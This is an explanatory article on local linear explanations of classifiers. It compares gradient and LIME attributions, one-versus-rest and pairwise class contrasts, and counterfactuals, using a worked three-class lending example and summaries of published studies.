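# Local linear explanations of classifiers: what boundary directions show and how they compare with counterfactuals

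## Classifiers, decision boundaries and two ways to explain a decision

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, such as a loan application or a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers now in use learned their rule from past examples, and the rule is often too large for anyone to follow from input to output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of a modern algorithm can include millions of interdependent variables. The people affected by a decision still want to know the reason for it, and so do the engineers responsible for the system. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain one decision at a time without describing the full rule. A local linear explanation approximates the classifier near one input with a linear function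 and treats the coefficients of that function as the importance of each feature. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that the classifier would put in a different class. Understanding either one requires some simple geometry, which comes first here.

### From features to a class

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, called features. The simplest function to apply to this list is a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and then adds a constant. In *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, Wang and Ji (2025) fit a linear function to apartment rents near Beihang University. The fitted monthly rent in yuan is 82.6 times the floor area in square metres, plus 228.4, so each extra square metre adds about 82.6 yuan, whatever the size of the apartment. With several features, a linear function is usually written w·x + b, where x is the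 list of features, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add".

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, called logits, one for each class, and picks the class with the highest logit. Statisticians also use "logit" for the logarithm of the odds, and the two uses are related. *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma, 2026) defines a multiclass linear classifier as one that gives each class its own weight vector and predicts the class whose vector has the largest inner product with the input. In a neural network, the logits are nonlinear functions of the features, but the network still picks the class with the highest logit.

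Many classifiers also report probabilities. The standard conversion is the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Softmax leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, which is why Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) work with the scores before softmax in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*.

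Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between those classes. This dependence on differences matters for explanations, because the probability of a class can rise while its own logit stays the same, if another logit falls. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images to show what a network had learned about a class. They maximised the class's logit rather than its probability, because an image can get a high probability for "goose" by looking unlike the other classes.

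### Decision boundaries

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes tie. With two classes, a single score determines the decision: the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second. For a linear classifier, this score is a linear function of the input, w·x + b. The classifier picks the first class where the score is positive and the second where it is negative, so the boundary is where w·x + b = 0. This is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more.

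The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. Any two points p and q on the boundary satisfy w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0, and subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(p − q) = 0. Because this dot product is zero, w is perpendicular to p − q. Since p − q can be any direction along the boundary, w is perpendicular to all of them, which makes it the boundary normal.

The vector w also points in the direction in which the score increases fastest. A step d changes the score by w·d, which equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. For a step of fixed length, only the cosine can vary, and it is largest, at 1, when the step points along w. If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, a step of length 1 along w raises the score by 5, a step of length 1 in the first feature raises it by 3, and a step parallel to the boundary leaves it unchanged. The shortest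 path to the boundary from (0, 0), where the score is −10, runs along w and has length 10/5 = 2.

Wang and colleagues conclude that for a two-class linear classifier the boundary normal is the only vector that faithfully explains the classification. Many other directions also raise the score, but they combine movement towards the boundary with movement parallel to it. The normal is the same for every input, so the same explanation applies to every decision. These two properties generally don't hold for classifiers with more than two classes or a curved score.

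With three or more classes, the boundary between classes i and j lies where their logits are equal and no other class has a higher logit. If the logits are linear, this boundary is a piece of a hyperplane whose normal is w_i − w_j, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The piece ends where a third class's logit becomes higher, and some pairs of classes may not share a boundary. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) accordingly describes a classifier with C classes as dividing the input space into "up to" C parts.

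Learning a linear classifier from noisy data is harder with three classes than with two, and Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the more intricate geometry. They note, for example, that a learned classifier can make few errors and still have a difference vector w_i − w_j that points in a very different direction from the true one, which can happen when hardly any inputs fall near the boundary between i and j. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a particular boundary normal matches the true one, even when it describes the classifier exactly.

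### Approximating a curved function with a straight one

For a neural network there is no single w to report. What calculus offers is a substitute that holds near one point. The first-order Taylor expansion of a function f around a point a is

f(x) ≈ f(a) + g·(x − a)

where g is the gradient of f at a, the list of rates at which f changes as each feature increases. The right-hand side is a linear function of x, and g does the work of w. Take f(x) = x² around the point 1, where the function has the value 1 and the slope 2. The approximation is 1 + 2(x − 1). At x = 1.1 it gives 1.2 against a true value of 1.21. At x = 2 it gives 3 against a true value of 4. Ten times the distance has produced a hundred times the error, because the first term that the approximation drops grows with the square of the distance. (*Saliency Learning*, a 2019 paper on training text models, writes out the series with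 that term included.)

Simonyan and colleagues applied this idea to image classification. They began with a linear score, where the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. The logit of a deep network is far from linear, so they approximated it linearly around the particular image and used the gradient in place of the weights. They also interpreted the largest entries of the gradient as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most.

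How far from the input such an approximation holds depends on the classifier. Wang and colleagues analyse a common type of neural network that is piecewise linear, so the expansion is exact within a region around the input and a different linear function applies beyond it. Other functions bend gradually. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, illustrate the problem with an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. They will probably still believe this if they learn that it has three wings, since a bee can lose a wing, but they may well decide that it is a fly if they learn that it has only two. A weight for "number of wings" that reflects only the first small change would be close to zero and would badly understate the effect of the second missing wing.

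### A list of weights, or another input

A local linear explanation is a list of features with a number for each. Baehrens and colleagues, who used gradients of the class probability, read the sign of a number as the direction in which the prediction moves when that feature increases slightly, and its size as the amount of influence. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that produces the numbers without a gradient. It queries the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. The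 list does not show how much the features would have to change to alter the prediction. It is also valid only within a limited range, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that it may mislead a recipient who does not know the limits.

A counterfactual explanation gives an alternative input and the resulting outcome. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got one with an income of £45,000. They define a counterfactual as a change to certain variables, with all others held constant, that makes the classifier return a different result. Ideally the change is as small as possible, although they add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the single closest one. The applicant can use a counterfactual without understanding how the model works. But each one describes very little of the classifier's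 behaviour, and a feature it leaves unchanged may still have played a part in the decision.

### The lending example

In a numerical example, an invented lender's model sorts applications into three classes: Reject, Refer (a member of staff looks at the application again) and Approve. The model uses two features, income (x1) and length of credit history (x2), both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The applicant is at (0, 0), with an average income and length of credit history.

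| Class | Logit | Logit at (0, 0) | Probability at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 2 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Refer | 1 + 2·x2 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Approve | 2·x1 | 0 | 0.090 |

The logit for Reject is constant, and the model chooses another class only if that class's logit exceeds it. A longer credit history raises the logit for Refer, a higher income raises the logit for Approve, and neither feature affects any other logit. No real lender would use so crude a model, but it is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation of it against the formulas. The logits are linear in the features, but softmax makes the probabilities nonlinear, so a linear explanation of the probability of Reject is an approximation even for this model.

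With income (x1) on the horizontal axis and credit history (x2) on the vertical axis, the classifier chooses Reject in the lower left region, where x1 is below 1 and x2 is below 0.5. All three logits equal 2 at the region's corner, (1, 0.5), and three decision boundaries start there. One runs horizontally to the left, with Reject below it and Refer above. Another runs straight down, with Reject on its left and Approve on its right. The third runs to the upper right along the line x2 = x1 − 0.5, with Refer above it and Approve below. Reject and Approve also tie on the line x1 = 1 above the corner, but Refer has a higher logit there, so that part of the line is not a decision boundary.

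The applicant is in the Reject region, half a unit below Refer and one unit to the left of Approve. Suppose the lender reports only the decision, and the applicant asks why. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, note that people who ask "Why P?" often mean "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is the foil, the alternative they have in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017), which urges the field to learn from the social sciences, adds that it may be hard to find out from the person asking what the foil is. This would hardly matter with two classes, since rejection would have only one alternative, but here it has two, and they lie in different directions. If the applicant asks "why was I rejected?", the plainest reading contrasts Reject with Refer and Approve together. If the question is "why was I not approved?", Approve is the target class, and a route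 into Refer does not answer it.

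## Choosing the classes to compare: one against the rest or one against another

A linear explanation approximates a single number, but a classifier with K classes has K logits, K probabilities and any combination of them. The usual choices are the probability of a class, its raw logit and the pairwise margin, which is one class's logit minus another's. The rejected applicant's question "Why was I rejected?" is about the probability of Reject, which falls when either Refer or Approve becomes more likely, whereas "Why was I not approved?" is about the margin between Approve and Reject. For the same applicant and model, the two explanations differ on which feature matters more, although both are correct.

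### The direction away from the predicted class

Baehrens and colleagues chose a probability. If the classifier puts an input x0 in class c, their explanation vector is the gradient, at x0, of the probability that the true class is something other than c:

ζ(x0) = ∇P(Y ≠ c | x) at x = x0

A positive entry in the vector means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class c less likely. Baehrens and colleagues describe the vectors as a flow away from the class. This is a one-versus-rest explanation because the probability of "not c" is the sum of the probabilities of all the other classes, so the vector does not show which of them becomes more likely.

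Baehrens and colleagues tested the method on a well-known data set of 150 iris flowers from three species (setosa, versicolor and virginica), using petal and sepal length and width as features. They pooled setosa and virginica into one class and trained a classifier to separate versicolor from them. The classifier compares a flower with the four most similar flowers in the training data, and it misclassified 4 of the 50 test flowers. Because it doesn't produce a smooth probability that can be differentiated, they fitted a smooth approximation to its outputs and took the gradient of that.

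Petal size mattered most, but in opposite directions for the two pooled species. Setosa flowers differ from versicolor because their petals are smaller, and virginica flowers because theirs are larger. The classifier gave both species the same label, "not versicolor", but explaining each flower separately revealed this difference, which a single list of reasons for the label would have hidden.

Each of those flowers had only one neighbouring class. A versicolor flower is harder to explain because its petals are intermediate in size, with another species on either side. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial data set of three clusters in a row, where the middle cluster is one class and the two outer clusters form the other. Only horizontal position matters for the classification. But the probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so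 the gradient there is zero and every feature gets an importance of zero. They suggest using second derivatives, which measure how sharply the probability curves in each direction. The direction of greatest curvature is horizontal, which identifies the relevant feature but does not distinguish left from right, since both lead out of the class.

The largest test by Baehrens and colleagues had only two classes, so there was no comparison to choose. They trained a classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features, and computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. They then ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and five known to counteract this effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142. This is good evidence that a gradient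 can recover real structure in a two-class problem, but the test did not cover cases where "the rest" contains several classes.

### What a one-versus-rest direction averages

For a classifier that uses softmax, a short derivation gives the answer. The logarithm of the probability of class c is

log p_c = z_c − log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Write ∇z_k for the gradient of the logit of class k. The gradient of the second term is the sum of exp(z_k)·∇z_k over all the classes, divided by the sum of the exponentials. Each exponential divided by that sum is a probability, so

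∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

The probabilities sum to 1, which means that ∇z_c is the same as Σ_k p_k ∇z_c. Substituting this gives

∇log p_c = Σ_k p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

Each bracket is the gradient of the pairwise margin between class c and class k, and it is zero when k = c. The direction that makes class c more likely is therefore a sum of pairwise directions, one for each rival, weighted by that rival's current probability. Dividing the sum by 1 − p_c turns it into a weighted average without changing its direction. Using the logarithm doesn't change the direction either, because ∇p_c is p_c times ∇log p_c. Baehrens and colleagues use −∇p_c, which points in the opposite direction to this average.

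The most likely rival usually dominates this average. If one rival has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.001, the second contributes almost nothing unless its margin is hundreds of times steeper. This is reasonable for finding what would most easily change the decision, but not for asking about the unlikely class, since the explanation contains almost no information about it. The row of clusters gives a zero vector because the two rivals are equally likely and their pairwise directions are opposite, so they cancel exactly, although each direction alone would be informative.

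### The gradients in the lending example

The logit gradients in the lending example are (0, 0) for Reject, (0, 2) for Refer and (2, 0) for Approve, with income first and credit history second. These gradients and the three probabilities at the point (0, 0) are enough to compute every explanation discussed so far.

| Number approximated | Income | Credit history | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log P(Reject) | 0.180 | 0.489 | Why Reject rather than anything else? |
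| P(Approve) | 0.164 | −0.044 | What makes Approve more likely, against Reject and Refer together? |
| Approve logit − Reject logit | 2 | 0 | Why Reject rather than Approve? |
| Refer logit − Reject logit | 0 | 2 | Why Reject rather than Refer? |
| Reject logit | 0 | 0 | None about the decision |

The rows are on different scales, so only the signs and the balance between the two features are comparable from row to row.

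The direction away from Reject is the sum 0.0900 × (2, 0) + 0.2447 × (0, 2), which is (0.180, 0.489). Multiplying it by the probability of Reject gives the vector that Baehrens and colleagues would report, (0.120, 0.326), which points the same way. Credit history gets 2.7 times the weight of income because Refer is currently 2.7 times as likely as Approve and each feature has an equally steep effect on its own class's logit. An applicant who followed this direction hoping for approval would end up in Refer.

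The gradient of P(Approve) has a small negative entry for credit history because a longer credit history raises only the logit for Refer. The probabilities must sum to 1, so Refer gains probability at the expense of both Approve and Reject. If the applicant's credit history rises from 0 to 0.5, the probability of Approve falls from 0.090 to 0.063 and the probability of Reject falls by the same proportion, from 0.665 to 0.468, so the odds of Approve against Reject do not change. The negative entry is correct for Approve against the other two classes combined, but it does not explain why the applicant was rejected rather than approved.

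The pairwise margin avoids this mistake because it does not include the Refer logit. The Approve logit minus the Reject logit is 2·x1 − 2, whose gradient is (2, 0) for every applicant, so only income affects the choice between these two classes. However, approval also requires the Approve logit to exceed the Refer logit, which the margin does not measure. For an applicant with a long credit history, that is the harder of the two conditions to meet.

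The raw Reject logit is the constant 2, so its gradient is (0, 0). Taken as an explanation, this would mean that neither income nor credit history affected the rejection, although increasing either could reverse it. The gradient misses both features because they affect the decision only through the logits of the other two classes.

A more general defect of raw logits is that an explanation based on a single one can depend on how the model happens to be written. Suppose the lender subtracts 2·x1 from all three logits. The differences between them stay the same, so every probability and decision does too. But the gradient of the Reject logit is now (−2, 0) and the gradient of the Approve logit is (0, 0), so income appears to have become a strong reason in the first explanation and disappeared from the second. The pairwise margins and the gradients of the probabilities are the same in both versions.

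### The same choice when fitting a surrogate

LIME usually fits its surrogate, the linear function that stands in for the classifier, to the probability of one class, so it gives one-versus-rest explanations for the same reason that the gradient does. How its coefficients for different classes relate to each other follows from the least-squares formula:

coefficients = (XᵀSX)⁻¹ XᵀS y

Here X holds the features of the altered copies of the input, together with a column of ones for the constant, S holds the weights of the copies, and y holds the outputs to fit. If the copies, weights and features are the same for every class, only y depends on the class. Subtracting the coefficients for one class from those for another then gives exactly the coefficients of a surrogate fitted to the difference between the two outputs. The coefficients of each feature also sum to zero over all the classes, because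 the probabilities always sum to 1 and the best linear fit to a constant has a coefficient of zero on every feature.

In a very small neighbourhood around the applicant, the surrogate's coefficients approach the gradients of the three probabilities:

| Class | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | −0.120 | −0.326 |
| Refer | −0.044 | 0.370 |
| Approve | 0.164 | −0.044 |

Both columns sum to zero because the class probabilities sum to one. Subtracting the Reject row from the Approve row gives (0.284, 0.282), so the two features have almost equal weight. This is the correct gradient of P(Approve) − P(Reject), but it is not the direction of the pairwise margin, (2, 0). A longer credit history lowers the probability of Reject more than that of Approve because Reject has the higher probability to begin with. To get the margin, the surrogate has to approximate the logits or the logarithms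 of the probabilities. The logarithm of P(Approve)/P(Reject) equals the Approve logit minus the Reject logit, so someone who can see only the probabilities can still fit a surrogate to the pairwise margin.

LIME limits the number of features to keep its explanations short, and choosing them separately for each class can break these relationships. Suppose each explanation in the lending example may keep only one feature, and the altered copies vary the two features independently, so that dropping one leaves the other's coefficient unchanged. The explanations for Reject and Refer would keep credit history, and the explanation for Approve would keep income. The columns would then sum to 0.164 and 0.044 instead of zero. Someone who subtracted Reject from Approve would get (0.164, 0.326) and conclude that credit history matters twice as much as income to the choice between them, when in fact credit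 history has no effect on that choice. Choosing one set of features for all the classes avoids the inconsistency, though a surrogate fitted to probabilities would still mix in the effect of Refer.

*LIMETREE* (2025) identifies another limitation of explaining one class at a time. A surrogate for class A models only the probability of A and groups all the other classes together. If the probability of A is 0.5 or less, the surrogate cannot show whether A is still the most probable class. In the lending model, an applicant at (0.9, 0.4) has a probability of Reject of 0.379, with 0.310 for each of the other classes, so the model rejects the application. An applicant at (0, 0.7) has almost the same probability of Reject, 0.381, but the model predicts Refer, which has a probability of 0.568. A surrogate for Reject could reproduce both Reject probabilities exactly without showing that the decisions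 differ.

*LIMETREE* replaces the separate linear surrogates with one small decision tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes. The tree divides the altered copies by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patch of an image is visible, and each leaf holds a probability for every class being explained. The method adds questions until the weighted squared error over these classes falls below a level the user sets. The explanations of all the classes come from the same tree, so they cannot contradict each other. The tree can also represent combinations of features that a linear function misses, but it has no coefficients and so does not provide a direction.

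The consistency argument is strongest against surrogates that may each use different features or, for trees, different splits. Ordinary least-squares surrogates that share copies, weights and features are already consistent, as the formula above shows. According to *LIMETREE*, a shallow tree can also fully reproduce the classifier's outputs under certain conditions, whereas a linear surrogate may predict a probability below 0 or above 1.

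### Methods that build in a contrast

Several explanation methods include a comparison between classes. Some compare the predicted class with a pool of other classes and some with only one, and it is not always clear from a method's name which it does.

In *"Why Not Other Classes?"* (2022), Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang take the explanation of the logit for the class of interest and subtract a weighted average of the explanations for all the other classes. Each rival's weight is its share of the probability that remains after removing the class of interest. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeat the experiments and note that for most gradient-based methods this is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit, which also follows from the decomposition above. The method is therefore still one-versus-rest.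 For Reject in the lending example, the weighted contrast is (−0.538, −1.462), which is exactly opposite to the direction away from Reject.

Eriksson and colleagues first tested nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, changing the pixels of each image very slightly in the direction given by an explanation. Changes that followed the explanation of the raw logit raised the class's logit, while those that followed the weighted contrast raised its probability and the classifier's accuracy. A simpler variant, which subtracts only the explanation for the strongest rival and so amounts to a pairwise margin, also raised both. Subtracting the unweighted average of the explanations for all the other classes worked no better than the raw logit. With so many classes, most in that average have nothing to do with the decision.

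Their next experiment used bird photographs in which the classifier gave its second-choice species a probability above 0.1. They computed heatmaps with GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the image regions relevant to a class, and then blurred everything except the regions marked as favouring that class. Before blurring, the second choice had on average 28.8% of the probability shared by the top two species. Keeping the regions from the raw-logit explanation raised this to 46.1%, and keeping those from the weighted contrast raised it to 75.9%. The raw-logit heatmaps for the two species also looked much alike, whereas the contrastive ones were nearly complementary. One would expect this if the raw logits respond to features that both birds share.

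Eriksson and colleagues point out that the result is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment scores explanations by their effect on a probability, which gives an explanation derived from that probability an obvious advantage over one derived from a logit. They also observe that researchers commonly computed gradients from the softmax output before 2022, so the original paper's main contribution is to show why this produces a contrast. The advantage largely disappeared when one species dominated. In images where the second choice had a probability below 0.1, keeping the favourable regions left the top species with a probability of 98.1% under the raw-logit explanation and 97.9% under the weighted contrast. The reproduction was difficult because the original paper contained an incorrect equation, reported the wrong limit on the pixel changes and did not link to working code.

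A person who asks "why this rather than that?" can also name the target class directly. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for answering such questions. The method gathers data points near the input, labels each by whether the classifier assigns it to the target class, and fits a decision tree that gives more weight to closer points. It then finds the leaf that contains the input and the nearest leaf that predicts the target class. The explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the second leaf but not to the first. Over three small data sets and four types of classifier, the explanations averaged 1.33 conditions. The trees' agreement with the classifier, measured by the F1 score, averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

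This method compares a named target class with all the other classes together. In the lending example, it is closest to the gradient of P(Approve), because a tree that separates Approve from both Reject and Refer may include a condition on credit history only to exclude Refer. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the method is not symmetrical, so "why A and not B?" and "why B and not A?" lead to different trees. Their tests always used the second most likely class as the target. For the rejected applicant that would be Refer, which is the wrong class for someone asking about approval. One of the three data sets, on diabetes, has only two classes, so it cannot be used to test whether pooling the other classes matters.

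Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, isolate the comparison between two classes. A typical neural network for text turns its input into a list of numbers, h, and then computes the logit for each class k as w_k·h, where w_k is that class's weight vector. This last step is linear, however complicated the earlier layers are, so the margin between the predicted class and the target class is u·h, where u is the difference between their weight vectors. Jacovi and colleagues project h onto u, which keeps the only part of h that affects the choice between the two classes and discards the rest.

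One method measures the importance of a piece of evidence by dividing the predicted class's probability by the combined probability of the predicted and target classes, first with the evidence and then without it. This ratio depends only on the margin between the two classes, so other classes cannot affect the result.

Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Earlier research had found that such models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences contain the same words. In this model, the overlap had an effect of 0.433 on the choice of entailment over neutral, but only 0.006 on the choice of entailment over contradiction. A one-versus-rest explanation would list word overlap as evidence for entailment without showing that almost all of its effect is on the choice between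 entailment and neutral.

In another experiment, Jacovi and colleagues studied a model that sorted short biographies into 27 professions. They removed gender information from the model's internal representation and looked for the pairs of professions where this mattered most. The largest effect by far, 0.804, was on the choice of paralegal over attorney, and the next largest, 0.225, was on the choice of professor over teacher. Men make up 9% of the paralegals in the data and 62% of the attorneys. When the researchers instead masked names and pronouns in the text, the share of paralegal against attorney fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 points against accountant and 0.02 points against composer. Someone checking the model for bias would learn much more from these pairwise results than from knowing only that gender affects the prediction of paralegal. However, the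 removal method erases only gender information that a linear function can detect, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores gender.

These experiments also suggest that explanations without a named target often use a specific one implicitly. Jacovi and colleagues print several examples of model mistakes and mark the word or phrase that influenced the model most. The phrase marked without a named target usually matched the phrase for one specific target, most often the correct answer. The softmax decomposition predicts something similar, since the most likely rival class dominates the average, and that rival is often the correct answer when a model makes a mistake. A few printed examples cannot establish how common these matches are.

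*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies the pairwise margin to images. It first extracts ten "concepts" for a class. These are recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, and they often correspond to a visible feature. The method then divides the margin between two classes among the concepts, and each concept's share is its score. A positive score means the concept favours the class of interest over its rival, and a negative score means the reverse.

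Their main example is the choice between beagle and English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. One concept from the beagle set had a strongly negative score, so it counted towards the foxhound, even though an ordinary explanation would present it as a feature of beagles. Another was among the most important concepts for beagles in general but contributed much less to this choice. Visser and colleagues then split each score into its effects on the beagle and foxhound logits. Several concepts raised both logits by large amounts, so much of their effect cancelled out. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often, more of the concepts raised the beagle logit with little effect on the ridgeback logit.

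This split is useful because a pairwise score can be small either when the concept is irrelevant to both classes or when it is strong evidence for both. In the lending example, if income raised the Approve and Reject logits equally, the margin between them would not depend on income, although higher income would still favor both classes over Refer.

Visser and colleagues also tested 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts for each pair. This changed the margin more than removing two random concepts did. It also had more effect than removing the two most important concepts for the class in general, most clearly when the ranking started with concepts that favour the rival. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact scores, because ten concepts only approximate the network's internal activity. The concepts also come from one class of the pair, so they may not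 include patterns specific to the rival.

The choice of comparison has larger consequences for language models, which have tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.02 and all other words 0.38 in total. In a one-versus-rest explanation of "are", the comparison with "is" gets a weight of 0.02/0.4, or 5%. The other 95% goes to comparisons with other words, such as "were" or "on". A user who wants to know whether the model detected that "keys" is plural needs the margin between "are" and "is". A language model typically computes its logits with a linear last layer, so subtracting one token's weight vector from the other's gives the direction that separates them.

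## Computing the direction at the input or at the boundary

After choosing which number to explain, one must also choose where to approximate it. In the lending example, the location doesn't affect the approximation of the pairwise margins, because the logits are linear. If a score is nonlinear, its gradient changes from point to point, so the ranking of the features can depend on whether one computes the gradient at the input or at the decision boundary.

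A two-class example with two features is enough to show this. The score is

s(x) = x2 + x1² − 1

and the classifier picks the positive class where the score is above zero. The boundary is the curve x2 = 1 − x1², an arch with its top at (0, 1). The input to explain, (0.5, 0), lies under the arch and has a score of −0.75. The gradient of the score is (2·x1, 1). At the input this is (1, 1), so the two features appear equally important.

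The shortest line from a point to a smooth curve meets the curve at a right angle. The step from the input to the nearest boundary point, (x1 − 0.5, x2), is therefore a multiple of the normal, (2·x1, 1), so x1 − 0.5 = 2·x1·x2. Replacing x2 with 1 − x1² gives 2·x1³ − x1 − 0.5 = 0, whose only real solution is x1 ≈ 0.885. The nearest boundary point is thus about (0.885, 0.217), at a distance of 0.442. The normal there is about (1.77, 1), which gives x1 77% more weight than x2.

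At a slightly different input, (0.4, 0), the two directions rank the features in opposite orders. The gradient at the input is (0.8, 1), so x2 ranks first, while the normal at the nearest boundary point is (1.71, 1), so x1 ranks first.

The distance to the boundary is almost the same along both directions. From (0.5, 0), a straight path along (1, 1) crosses the arch after a distance of 0.457, only 3% farther than the shortest path. Two explanations can therefore give very different feature weights even when their distances are similar, which matters for the experiments below that score explanations by distance.

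### The gradient at the input

Neural network software computes a gradient by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. One backward pass gives the score's rate of change for every feature. Someone who can query a classifier but cannot look inside it can estimate the same rates by moving each feature slightly up and down. In the example, x1 = 0.4 gives a score of −0.84 and x1 = 0.6 gives −0.64, so the score rises by 0.20 over a distance of 0.2, a rate of 1. This method takes two queries per feature, which means 40 queries for a loan application with twenty features and 300,000 for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values.

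Neither approach works for classifiers whose outputs change in jumps. A decision tree gives the same output everywhere within a leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the same is true of a random forest, which averages many trees. Baehrens and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by differentiating a smooth approximation of the classifier. LIME uses no derivatives and instead fits a regression to the effects of larger changes to the input.

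### How LIME fits its surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues separate the features that the classifier uses from the components that appear in the explanation. A text classifier may work on embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words, but its explanation should refer to the words themselves. For an image, the components are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. LIME represents the input as a list of ones, one for each word or patch, and an altered copy as the same list with some of the ones changed to zeros. The algorithm then has five steps:

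1. Pick at random how many components to keep, and then which ones. The result is a list z′ of ones and zeros.
2. Turn z′ back into an input z that the classifier accepts. For text, this means deleting the missing words. For an image, it means greying out the missing patches.
3. Query the classifier on z and record f(z), the probability of the class to explain.
4. Give the copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
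5. After repeating this for all the copies, fit a linear function g(z′) = w·z′ to the recorded probabilities.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error, summed over all the copies:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z′)]²

The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, copies at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02. LIME also limits w to at most K nonzero coefficients. An exact search for the best K would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those K by ordinary least squares.

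The text and image versions follow the same steps but measure distance differently. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which is based on the angle between two lists of numbers, and straight-line distance for images. The running time depends mainly on how long the classifier takes to make predictions. In 2016, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

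In both versions, a coefficient measures the difference between having a component and lacking it, not a rate of change. For one photograph of an acoustic guitar, the network's first choice was "electric guitar", and LIME marked the patches covering the fretboard as evidence for it. Because the copies only remove components, no coefficient can describe the effect of adding a word that the text does not contain. The chosen components also cannot capture some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro", which the presence or absence of patches cannot explain.

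Deleting a continuous feature, such as income or age, makes little sense, so these features need a different kind of copy. According to *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020), the original paper does not specify how to sample them. The LIME software draws each feature independently from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, so a copy may combine values that rarely occur together. These samples come from the whole range of the data, whatever the input, so only the weights make the explanation local. The kernel that sets the weights has a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.

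Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a classifier uses. They trained decision trees and logistic regression models on book and DVD reviews and restricted each model to at most ten words for any one review, so that the words it used were known. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of these words on average. The method of Baehrens and colleagues, which takes the gradient of a smooth approximation to the classifier, recovered far fewer, probably because the approximation was poor with so many features. This is good evidence that LIME's text version finds the right words, but the experiment didn't test the sizes of the coefficients or the sampling that the software uses for tables.

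### Why the centre of the neighbourhood matters

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) criticize the tabular version in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They distinguish global features, which influence predictions across the whole data set, from local features, which matter only in a small area. In a decision tree, global features tend to appear near the root and local ones near the leaves. They argue that when a surrogate learns from samples of the whole data set, global influences tend to mask local ones.

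They illustrated the problem with 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moon shapes and a random forest trained to separate them. For three widely spaced inputs, they drew the line where LIME's surrogate gives both classes a probability of 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, although the parts of the forest's boundary near those inputs ran in different directions. For one input, LIME's line sloped upwards while the nearest part of the boundary sloped downwards.

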